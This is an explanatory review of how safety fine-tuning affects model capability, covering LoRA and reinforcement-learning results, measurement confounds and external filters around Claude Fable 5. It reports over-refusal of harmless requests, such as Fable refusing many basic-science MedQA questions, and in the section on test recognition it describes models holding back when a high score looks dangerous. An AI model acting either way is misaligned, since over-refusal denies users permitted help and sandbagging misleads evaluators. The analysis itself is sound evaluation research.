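Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how training can alter a model. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. At rank 1, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million, so training needs less memory.

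In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with training all the weights, using three chat models. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, and in some runs added 12,000 general examples. The table gives their results for two of the models. The jailbreak column shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one test, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

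| | Jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.20 | 80.94 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.40 | 79.69 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.40 | 79.94 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.20 | 81.16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B before | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.80 | 68.63 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.60 | 66.28 |
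| All weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.00 | 64.63 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.60 | 68.40 |

LoRA beats the mixed-data run in every column on Qwen. On Llama, it does so in every column except MMLU, where the general data raised the score well above the original model's. The third model, Mistral-7B, lost 89 per cent of its MMLU score when the researchers trained all its weights on safety data, and 6 per cent when they used LoRA.

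Llama's MMLU score of 9.34 is well below the 25 or so that guessing among four options would give, so it can't be a measure of lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models frequently refused harmless requests. Direct preference optimisation on the same safety data also cut Llama's MMLU score to about 12 but left its MATH-500 score unchanged. Much of the collapse is therefore probably over-refusal, which is a real problem for users but a different one from worse reasoning.

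The usual remedy is to mix in general data. In these experiments, larger shares of general data protected capability but left the model easier to jailbreak. General examples from the LIMA dataset gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of capability, while those from the OpenOrca dataset gave the smallest of both. A developer who trains all the weights has to search for a good mixture, which also uses compute.

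Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested LoRA at ranks as low as 1. They trained DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on the DirectRefusal dataset, saved a checkpoint after every epoch, and plotted safety against accuracy on AIME, GPQA and two coding tests, with eight answers per question. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept accuracy close to the original. The 14-billion-weight model got slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion one slightly worse at AIME, while the smallest improved a little. Full fine-tuning changed most layers of the largest model in dozens of directions, far more than refusal seems to need.

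Their explanation uses a simple linear model with an old task (reasoning) and a new one (safety) that depend on separate parts of the input. The data for the new task contain slight noise in the directions that the old task uses. Full training learns to ignore this noise, which wipes out the old skill. LoRA at the right rank has only enough capacity to learn the new task. Any spare rank, called the overshoot, goes towards erasing the old one, and the resulting error is at most proportional to

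overshoot ÷ intrinsic dimension of the old skill

where the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the skill is spread over. A skill spread over a hundred directions loses little if training erases one or two. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA will protect reasoning well and simpler skills badly. The researchers report one confirmation, a chat model with 1.5 billion weights on which LoRA gave a poor trade-off.

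Other results fit less well. Mou and colleagues also trained ordinary chat models, and LoRA worked on them. The distinction between reasoning and simpler skills doesn't explain this difference, though both findings can be right, since Mou's models were about five times larger and were evaluated on different tests. LoRA has also failed on reasoning models. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that training four of them with LoRA on SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent, even with extra reasoning data in the mix. A low rank may be enough for short refusals but not for long safety reasoning, which presumably takes more directions to learn.

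Rewriting and LoRA may also work together. In the DGR experiments, s1.1-7B reached a safety score of 98.7 and a reasoning average of 59.2, slightly above its original 57.8, after training with a rank-16 adapter on rewritten DirectRefusal data. The control run on unrewritten data did not change the model's scores on any of the three safety tests, so it does not help separate the effects of rewriting and LoRA.

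### Reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning that developers use for safety trains a model on answers it has generated itself, which researchers call on-policy training. If unfamiliar text causes much of the loss, on-policy training should reduce capabilities less than imitating another model does. The results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with that but don't establish it.

Their method, SAVeR², begins with brief supervised training on 100 prompts. Reinforcement learning follows, with GPT-4o grading each reply to a harmful request. It checks whether the reasoning considers safety, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal comes with useful advice. The same updates include mathematics, code and general problems, with automatic checks of the answers. If the safety gradient g_s opposes the reasoning gradient g_r,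 the method removes the opposing part:

g̃_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) ÷ ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The corrected gradient no longer points against the reasoning objective, so a small enough safety step should not lower reasoning performance. This guarantee is approximate because real steps have a finite size, and it covers only the kinds of problems in the training mix.

The researchers trained three DeepSeek models and averaged their scores on AIME, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench (contest programming problems), HumanEval and MMLU. They compared SAVeR² with plain reinforcement learning on a single safe-or-unsafe reward and with supervised training on STAR-1.

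| | Before | SAVeR² | Plain reinforcement learning | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.94 | 47.39 | 44.21 | 43.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 61.75 | 61.46 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 72.49 | 68.70 |

SAVeR² also produced the safest models, raising the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 44.0 to 92.8. Plain reinforcement learning lost less than STAR-1 at every size, but the two are practically equal at 7 billion. At that size, the previous section's method gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points for a difference between two of these averages, mostly because of AIME, and all the changes in the table are smaller than that.

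The comparison with the original model also favors SAVeR², because its training on mathematics and code could hide a real loss of a few points. The table doesn't include a model trained on the reasoning data alone, which is the baseline in the researchers' derivation.

Removing the gradient correction lowered the 7-billion model's MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.7 to 32.5. The LiveCodeBench drop is two problems out of 166. The correction may well help, but these differences are too small to show that it does.

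### Coding losses

The same training affects scores on short programming exercises and contest problems differently. Scores on HumanEval, which tests the writing of single functions, fell by 6 per cent or less in nearly all the runs by Mou and colleagues. The exception was Mistral-7B after direct preference optimisation of all its weights on safety data. Its HumanEval score fell from 40.2 to 21.7, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge were close to zero.

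Jiang and colleagues found that training on GPT-3.5's safe answers cut R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3 to 14.5 and R1-8B's from 40.4 to 17.4. Training on the SafeChain answers changed neither score by more than 0.3 points. The GPT-3.5 answers have no chain of thought, and a model that has learned to answer without one will do worse on problems that need planning. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model's LiveCodeBench score also fell, from 39.8 to 33.7, although its overall average barely changed. The drop is ten problems out of 166, which chance could explain.

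A method by Niu and colleagues keeps safety updates away from directions used by other skills. According to Young, its losses were below 1 per cent on most benchmarks, and the exceptions were also in mathematics and coding. A developer who reports only HumanEval or a broad average could miss losses like these.

### Can the cost be zero or negative?

Jiang and colleagues wrote that SafeChain preserved reasoning on all six benchmarks and might improve it. Some gains look large, with R1-8B going from 16.7 to 43.3 on AIME and R1-7B from 39.0 to 63.4 on HumanEval.

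Neither gain is good evidence of better reasoning. On AIME, the model got thirteen answers right instead of five, but with only one attempt at each question, and R1-7B's score fell from twelve to ten. The HumanEval gain starts from a suspiciously low score, since Sun and colleagues measured 89.6 for the same model before safety training. Jiang and colleagues penalised repeated tokens in their coding tests, which may have lowered the original model's score. Training on GPT-3.5's answers raised the HumanEval score almost as much, to 62.2, while sharply lowering the LiveCodeBench score. Both kinds of training may just have made the model less sensitive to a flaw in the test.

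Later attempts found losses. Huang and colleagues' s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points on average, which they say contradicts the SafeChain claim. But they trained larger models and used only 1,000 SafeChain examples, all harmful requests. More than half of the full 40,000 are harmless requests with helpful answers, which might well protect a model's other abilities. The 20 per cent loss in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* is harder to dismiss, because two of its four models were R1-7B and R1-8B. That experiment used LoRA and added data, so it isn't an exact repetition either, but together the two results make an improvement unlikely.

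A small loss of capability can also reflect a small effect on safety. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares SafeChain with a newer method that teaches the model to judge a request before it starts reasoning. SafeChain and the newer method scored almost the same on MATH-500 (90.2 and 90.7) and on a stricter version of HumanEval (61.6 and 60.3). But harmful requests still succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time after SafeChain, down from 66.0, and only 5.4 per cent of the time after the newer method. In this case at least, the much larger safety gain came with almost no extra loss of capability.

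*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more generally that the way some techniques align a system also makes it more capable. Its chief example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models less toxic and so much more useful that every leading company adopted it. The essay notes that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. Another example is rewarding a model for each good step of reasoning, which the essay says made OpenAI's o1 both more capable and harder to jailbreak.

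A commenter on the essay objects that the gain may come from the half of the training that teaches helpfulness. The commenter doubts that capability would suffer if raters ignored harm and rewarded only helpfulness, and expects that users would count the missing refusals as an improvement. Another commenter points out that the alignment work still had a cost if the company could have bought more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. The essay's author replies to the first that feedback training changes much more than refusals. To the second, the author replies that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability.

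The essay is probably right about alignment in the broad sense, since people prefer a model that does what they ask. But the objection about helpfulness is decisive for safety fine-tuning, because a chat model's advantage over its base model doesn't show what refusal training added or removed. Only a comparison with a matched helpful-only model could show that. The evidence so far suggests that careful methods could plausibly keep the capability loss close to zero, but it gives little reason to expect a gain.

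### A geometric theory of the tax

Young's theory is a possible explanation for why safety training might harm some capabilities and not others. It assigns safety and each capability a direction in a space of d dimensions, where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent the input at each layer. A capability's direction c is the direction in which a small shift improves it fastest. Training shifts the representation by δ, whose length is at most B. If v is the safety direction, the safety gain is v·δ and the change in capability is c·δ.

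For several capabilities at once, the tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space their directions span. The largest safety gain that leaves all of them untouched is

B √(1 − τ)

If the safety direction makes an angle of 60 degrees with a single capability direction, τ is 0.25, and the developer can still get 87 per cent of the maximum safety gain without losing any of that capability, provided that training avoids the part the two directions share. Even a considerable overlap therefore need not cause a large capability loss.

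Young splits the tax rate into two parts. The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from overlaps in the tasks themselves. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require modelling what a reader believes, and a bigger model will not remove that overlap. The other part arises because a model packs many unrelated features into a limited space, and some overlap by accident. If m′ unrelated capabilities point in random directions, this part is about m′/d, where d is the model's width. With 100 capabilities and a width of 4,096, it is about 2.4 per cent. Doubling the width halves it if the number of capabilities stays fixed, but it doesn't shrink if that number grows in proportion to the width.

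Young's definition of the tax rate is flawed because it squares the overlap between the safety and capability directions, which discards the sign. If the two directions coincide, Young's formulas make every safety gain an equal capability gain, which is the best possible case. Yet the tax rate is 1, the same as when the directions are opposite, and Young describes coinciding directions as the hard case. Another result in the theory does allow a negative tax, with capability improvements adding to safety when the two directions align. A usable measure would have to report the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

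The theory also assumes that the changes made by training are small, roughly the same for every input, and captured by a single layer. The m′/d rule also requires unrelated features to point in random directions, and Young acknowledges that real models don't learn features this way. The analysis covers only average performance. Young expects that making a model resist determined attacks would reduce its capability more.

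Young reports no experiments. He shows that earlier findings fit the theory, including the small losses with LoRA, but concedes that they would fit any theory in which the trade-off can vary smoothly from total to none. As a test, he proposes measuring the tax rate for each task across models of increasing width. If the rate keeps falling, that would suggest accidental overlap, and if it levels off, that would suggest an irreducible loss. Published benchmark losses alone are not enough for this test, because they also depend on the data and the training method.

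### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Larger models seem to lose less. The DGR researchers trained s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal data, and on the three tests given to both models, the average loss was 47 points for the 7B model and 26 for the 32B model. Rewriting the data reduced both losses to about 9 points, which nearly eliminated the advantage of size.

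Even the result for the larger model is not very stable. It lost 18 points on MATH500, while Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 43 with the same model, data set, learning rate and number of epochs. The two teams' GPQA scores after training agree almost exactly. The teams may have graded the MATH500 answers differently or cut them off at different lengths, or the training runs may have differed.

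Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, using 1,024 chips. The share of safe answers on one test rose from 94.6 to 98.8 per cent, and MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This experiment is the closest of these to a frontier developer's work, and the loss is small. But the main comparison for this model doesn't include mathematics or coding scores, and results from the smaller models suggest that those abilities are the most important to check for losses.

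The largest measured losses probably overstate what happens at a frontier company. They come from training a finished reasoning model for several passes on refusals it did not write, updating all of its weights and including no other data to preserve its abilities. A company can have its own model write the answers, mix safety examples with other training data, and discard a version that scores badly, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so.

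These results don't show that the loss is zero. Frontier developers also set harder requirements for safety training than these experiments did, including resistance to skilled attackers and fine judgements about dual-use science, and those requirements may interfere with more of what the model knows. The tests above consist almost entirely of short questions with a known answer, but customers increasingly use models for software tasks that last hours. In those tasks, a slight tendency to stop early or avoid a legitimate security problem could matter more than losing a few points on MATH-500.

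## Why a drop in scores may not be due to safety training

A model's score can drop after safety fine-tuning by more than sampling noise would explain, even when the safety examples did not make the model less capable. The developer may have done other training between the two tests. The grading program may have counted refusals as wrong answers, or failed to parse a right answer in an unexpected format. These other causes are called confounds, and most have a known control.

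### Several kinds of training at once

A developer might start with a model that scores 60 on a reasoning test and make three more versions of it, one with reasoning training, one with safety training and one with both.

| | No safety training | Safety training | Effect of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Reasoning training | 72 | 67 | −5 |

Safety training lowers the score by 2 points on its own and by 5 points after reasoning training. Statisticians call the difference between those effects, −3, the interaction. It could simply mean that a more skilled model has more skill to lose. Somebody who compares only the original model with the finished one finds a gain of 7 points and could easily conclude that safety training didn't lower the score.

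A company that will do the reasoning training anyway should report the 5-point loss. Scores taken after each stage show this loss here only because the safety training came last. If the company had done the safety training first and still finished at 67, those scores would show a 2-point loss from safety training and a 9-point gain from reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues published three of the four cells for s1.1-32B, leaving out the Qwen chat model trained on the refusals without any reasoning training. The model and data are public and the training is short, so anyone with the hardware could measure the missing cell. The estimated interaction would still be noisy because it combines four scores. Without pairing, its standard error is twice that of a single score, or about 7 points on GPQA Diamond.

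The effect of safety training is harder to isolate in commercial models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report, gives the model's scores before and after its last stage of reinforcement learning. The model's score fell from 66.9 to 63.7 on a test of factual questions in Chinese, but rose from 78.1 to 79.8 on the AIME mathematics exam. This stage rewarded correct reasoning, helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language. The harmlessness reward may have caused the drop on the Chinese test, perhaps through refusals, but so may any of the other rewards. DeepSeek found in a separate experiment that the language reward slightly lowers performance, and anyone who attributed the whole before-and-after difference to safety training would wrongly include that loss. The gain on AIME doesn't rule out a loss from safety training, because the reasoning reward could have outweighed it.

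DeepSeek added the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Comparing a checkpoint from step 1,300 with the model at the end of the stage would therefore exclude the effects of most of the reasoning training. Separating the effect of the harmlessness reward from that of the helpfulness reward would require another training run.

Older figures also combine the effects of safety training with those of other training. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Nori and colleagues that safety tuning lowered GPT-4's medical exam scores by three to five points compared with its base model. That gap also includes the effects of instruction tuning.

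Even a fully published training sequence may not show whether safety training caused a drop in scores. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The final reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.6 per cent of one set of harmful requests, against 3.9 per cent for the final ordinary chat model. Both came from the same base model, but their training data and objectives differed, and the researchers decline to attribute the gap to reasoning training. The same caution would apply to a difference in the two models' capability scores.

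### Forgetting that any training would cause

Training a network on almost anything new can make it worse at what it could already do, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Comparing scores before and after safety training therefore tends to overstate the effect of the safety content, because the drop includes this general damage. The control is a second run from the same checkpoint on neutral data, with the same learning rate and the same number of examples, tokens and passes. If the model scores 80 before training, 77 after the neutral run and 72 after the safety run, the safety content accounts for 5 of the 8 points lost.

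The model's score has still dropped 8 points, and a customer won't care why. The control is useful to anyone trying to reduce the drop, because gentler training might recover 3 of those points, but recovering the other 5 probably requires different safety data.

Huang and colleagues did not run this control. The nearest published experiment, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured lost safety instead of lost capability. The researchers fine-tuned models on two public sets of harmless questions, using human-written answers in one run and the model's own answers in the other. The models trained on their own answers stayed much safer, which suggests that most of the loss came from the unfamiliar text and little from fine-tuning itself. This fits the smaller losses from rewritten safety data, and part of the "safety tax" may actually come from training on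 unfamiliar text.

Neutral data also has to match the safety data in form. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that training on refusals without any reasoning substantially lowered a model's reasoning scores, while adding safety reasoning in a fixed structure fully preserved them. Both runs taught the model to refuse, so refusal alone can't explain the difference. In a similar test in *ThinkSafe* (2026), removing the reasoning from the safety data lowered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score from 67.6 to 64.1. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilized the model, though they say the test doesn't isolate that mechanism.

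The same thing can happen without any safety data. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary data with empty thinking sections. The model wrote valid reasoning for only about 10 per cent of a set of chemistry questions by step 400, and for none by step 700, with both random seeds. A good control for DirectRefusal would therefore pair harmless questions with one short, fixed thought and a brief answer. If training on those examples did as much damage as training on the refusals, the short thinking would be the cause.

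Training settings can also affect scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers often choose these settings arbitrarily, and that they should instead choose them by how well the model learns its intended task. In one experiment, they taught Llama-8B school arithmetic with ordinary LoRA and with SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's weight changes to preserve its earlier safety training. They varied the rank, the layers and the number of epochs.

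| | Accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

SafeLoRA lowers capability scores by either 0.7 or 18.7 points, depending on which version the researcher picks, and the version with the larger drop reduces harmful replies by only another 0.7 points. A researcher who reports only the safest version will greatly overstate the unavoidable drop in capability. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the selection rule before looking at the results and applying it to every run, including the neutral one.

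### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Most benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right before safety training. Afterwards it gets 142 right and 48 wrong, and refuses 10. Its overall accuracy falls from 75 to 71 per cent, but its accuracy on the 190 questions it attempted is 74.7 per cent.

A customer who wants to know how often the model will answer correctly needs the 71 per cent figure. The 74.7 per cent figure is a better guide to whether the model has kept its knowledge, but it can mislead if the refused questions were unusually easy or hard. Scoring the original model on the same 190 questions would check for this. If the original model answered 8 of the 10 refused questions correctly, it also got 142 of the 190 right, so there is no net loss on the questions both versions attempted. If it answered only 3 of the 10 correctly,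 it got 147 of the 190 right, so the trained model has lost a net five right answers, even though 74.7 per cent is close to the original model's overall score of 75 per cent.

The effect can be much larger in practice. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 eight biomedical tests in mid-2026 and recorded refusals separately. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, it scored 79.7 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But it refused 222 of the questions and got 96.6 per cent of the others right. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, it refused 99.4 per cent of cases, so its score there hardly measures its medical knowledge.

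Fable's refusals were far from random. On MedQA, 92 per cent of the questions it refused were basic-science questions from the first stage of the American licensing exam, compared with 45 per cent of those it answered. The refused questions also tended to be easy. Fable missed 258 questions, of which it refused 222 and got 36 wrong. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly, so they must all have been right on at least 179 of the refused questions.

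The researchers claim that Fable matched or beat every other model on the questions it answered, but they compare its 96.6 per cent on those questions with the other models' scores on the whole test, which weakens the claim. GPT-5 scored 96.0 per cent on the whole test, and the published totals show only that it scored between 95.1 and 99.2 per cent on the 1,051 questions Fable attempted. The researchers could calculate the exact figure from the individual answers, which they have. Their main finding, that refusals caused most of the apparent decline, holds whatever that figure is.

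It is also unclear whether safety fine-tuning caused these refusals, because Anthropic runs filters around the model. Many of the refusals came back with no text, which Okonkwo and colleagues think is consistent with a block before the model started answering. They write that they can't tell from outside whether the documented filter was responsible. If it was, the 17 points between 79.7 and 96.6 are due to external safeguards, and it would be wrong to report them as a capability cost of training.

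### Format, length and thinking time

Safety training can change how a model formats its answers or how long it reasons, and either change may lower its score under automated grading even if its ability is unchanged. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do much worse when the prompt departs from the format they were trained on. They also found that a low limit on output length cuts off reasoning before the model reaches an answer, including in the s1.1 models used in several safety-tax experiments.

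A tight token limit can bias the result in either direction. If safety training makes a model reason for longer, more of its answers run past the limit and the measured loss is too large. If training on short refusals makes it reason less, the limit mainly lowers the original model's score, which can hide part of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the Qwen chat model's 57.4. Some of that gap may be due to forgetting, but s1.1-7B reasons at length and probably also ran out of tokens on many questions.

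In the same table, the Qwen chat model scores 19.2 on MATH500. Mou and colleagues measured 71.2 for what appears to be the same model. The two measurements don't differ in safety training, so the 52-point difference almost certainly comes from prompts, length limits or grading. It is larger than any average loss in the safety-tax experiments.

Settings can change safety scores too. Latif and colleagues switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on model size. Researchers who compare a model before and after safety training, but turn thinking on for only one of the tests, would mistake a difference like this for an effect of training.

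Unusual output can also cause errors in automated safety grading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-8B on harmless multiple-choice science questions, and its harmfulness score rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. Models trained this way had begun to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the grading model, Llama Guard, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Such errors would distort any comparison of capability lost with safety gained. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model, because a high value can reveal incoherent replies.

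To control for format, a researcher can run both the original and safety-trained models with several prompt templates and output limits, report how many answers were cut off or unreadable, and read a sample of the failures by hand. If the safety-trained model catches up when it is allowed more tokens, it needs more compute to reach the same score, and Leike's measure of extra compute describes that better than a loss of points.

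### Abilities that are hidden, not lost

A model can stop using an ability it still has. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps.

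To find out whether the model had lost the facts, they retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent, and still reached 96 per cent when they did this at the end of training on the new people. The retraining didn't include the people in the test, so the model must have kept the facts about them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. In their simplified model, what the network stores about any fact is partly shared with all other facts, and α measures the shared part. While the model trains on new facts, the internal representation h of every old fact changes at a rate of roughly

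dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the old facts move in the same direction, towards the answers that are common in the new data. The facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information survives, but the model now reads out the wrong answers. Once it has learned the new facts, a normalisation step inside the network reverses much of the shift. Recall of the old facts then partly returns, even though they never reappear in training. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and slowly erase them for good.

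The collapse occurs when the new answers are concentrated in one region of the possible outputs. A thousand nearly identical refusals could plausibly have a similar effect, although Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, not reasoning. If they do, the measured drop in score would depend on when the researcher stops training and tests the model. Testing several checkpoints would show whether the score recovers.

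Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is a simple test for hidden ability. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about law and safety, and a single example raised every model's accuracy. In some models it did so by reducing refusals, so the researcher has to count refusals here too. The test works poorly for some reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that examples in the prompt consistently lower the model's performance, so a score that stayed low with examples would not show that an ability was gone.

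Brief retraining is a stronger test. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), hidden ability often returns after one to three passes through 50 to 100 examples, whereas reversing real forgetting takes extensive retraining on the full data. To test reasoning, the researcher would retrain the model on a small set of mathematics problems that are not in the test. But this could also teach the model something new, which the biography experiment ruled out by design. The reference model therefore needs the same retraining. If the gap between the two versions then closes, that is evidence of hidden ability.

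Retraining can also undo the safety training. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent cut its safety score from 100 per cent to 0, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99. The researcher should measure safety again after the retraining. If the model's mathematical ability returns only when the harmful answers do, the developer can't offer a model that is both safe and good at mathematics. The loss is then a real capability cost of that safety training, even though the ability was never erased.

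### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Benchmark scores can partly reflect memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes between test questions entering the training data and developers tuning a model to a test's style without using its questions. When the researchers modified the tasks in the MaxxBench benchmark, scores fell by 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

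If the reference model has memorised test answers and safety training disturbs that memory, the score falls even though the model is no worse at solving new problems. A real loss can also be hidden if other data in the safety run resemble the test and raise the score, or if both versions have memorised so much of the test that they score near the maximum.

To distinguish forgotten test answers from lost ability, evaluators can test the model before and after safety training on both the original questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If its score falls from 90 to 82 on the original questions but only from 76 to 75 on the new ones, most of the 8-point drop comes from forgetting memorized answers, and the loss of general ability is probably closer to 1 point.

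Differences in how familiar models are with a type of task need a different control. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses train-before-test, a method that gives every model the same training on a task before comparing them. This is close to the retraining test for hidden ability, so if the gap in scores closes after training, it could mean either that safety training had hidden the skill or that the reference model was more used to the task. The results also depend on the training set. Different sets of reasoning problems can give the same model quite different scores, and the training data supplied with MMLU focus on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a replacement that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. Neither method can remove the advantage of having seen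 the test questions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might refuse more often than it would with a customer, work more carefully, or hold back on tasks where a high score would look dangerous. If the reference model underperforms, as Anthropic's helpful-only version occasionally did on some biology tasks, the measured drop in capability will be too small.

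On ordinary benchmarks, the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested may largely cancel out. A multiple-choice science question looks like a test to the model both before and after safety training, and if both versions respond in the same way, the difference between their scores is unaffected. But if safety training has made the model better at recognising tests or has changed how it reacts to them, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

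To check whether test recognition explains the gap in scores, a researcher can give both versions of the model the same tasks in two forms, once as an obvious test and once as realistic work, such as a programming question set inside an ordinary software project. If the gap is the same in both forms, test recognition probably isn't causing it. Reading the models' reasoning for remarks about being tested can help, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This is the hardest confound to rule out, because researchers can't be sure that the model takes the realistic tasks for real work.

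### What outsiders can check

Outsiders testing a closed model can count refusals, try different prompts and write new questions, as far as the company's interface allows. They usually can't read the model's full reasoning, and as the study of Fable 5 shows, they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

Open weights make most of the other controls possible. An outsider can run the model without external filters, set any output limit and retrain it briefly to look for hidden abilities. They can also add their own safety training and compare it with a neutral training run, extending what Huang and colleagues did. But that measures how much the outsider's safety training lowers scores. The developer's safety training is already in the released weights, and no outside test can recover the version that lacks only that training.

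To test whether safety training caused a drop in scores, outsiders need earlier checkpoints and the training data, both of which the Allen Institute published for Olmo 3. A group with enough chips could repeat the supervised stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with neutral prompts in place of the safety prompts. It would also have to repeat the later stages, because they made the model safer too. Outsiders can also search the published data for leaked test questions, whereas for models with unpublished data they have to infer leaks from scores on modified tasks.

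For a closed frontier model, only the developer can train the matched version without safety data, complete the two-by-two comparison and search the training data. The developer should also be able to tell from its logs whether the model or a filter refused each question. This requires no extra training, so it could report the number of refusals from each with every benchmark score.

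## Costs of filters and monitors, which are not costs of training

In July 2026, Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, and users complained that it had become less capable. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found the cause in a day. A filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older and weaker model, while Fable 5's weights had not changed.

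Filters, monitors and routing rules are external safeguards that operate outside a model without changing its weights. They can lower a product's scores, slow it down and use a good deal of compute, but these effects are not costs of safety fine-tuning.

### How Fable passes requests to another model

Fable and Mythos share weights, but Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. In its June launch announcement for version 5, Anthropic describes Fable's filters as classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead of Fable, and the user is notified.

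Anthropic set these filters cautiously and warned that they would catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus. The day after the launch, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

For a customer, a weaker model's answer is usually better than a refusal. For a tester, it means that the score belongs to two models at once. If the filters divert a share f of the tasks, then

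observed score = (1 − f) × Fable's score on the tasks it keeps + f × Opus's score on the tasks it takes over

Suppose f, the share of tasks diverted from Fable to Opus, is 5 per cent, and on those tasks Fable would have scored 70 and Opus scores 50. The overall score falls by 1 point. If the tester counts every diverted task as a failure, it falls by 3.5 points.

Anthropic has used both scoring rules. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each got zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, according to the Fable 5.1 system card. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 again got zero on such tasks, but fallback models completed them for Fable 5.1. Fable's AutomationBench score rose from 17.1 to 31.4 between the two versions, and some of that rise may come from the change in scoring rule.

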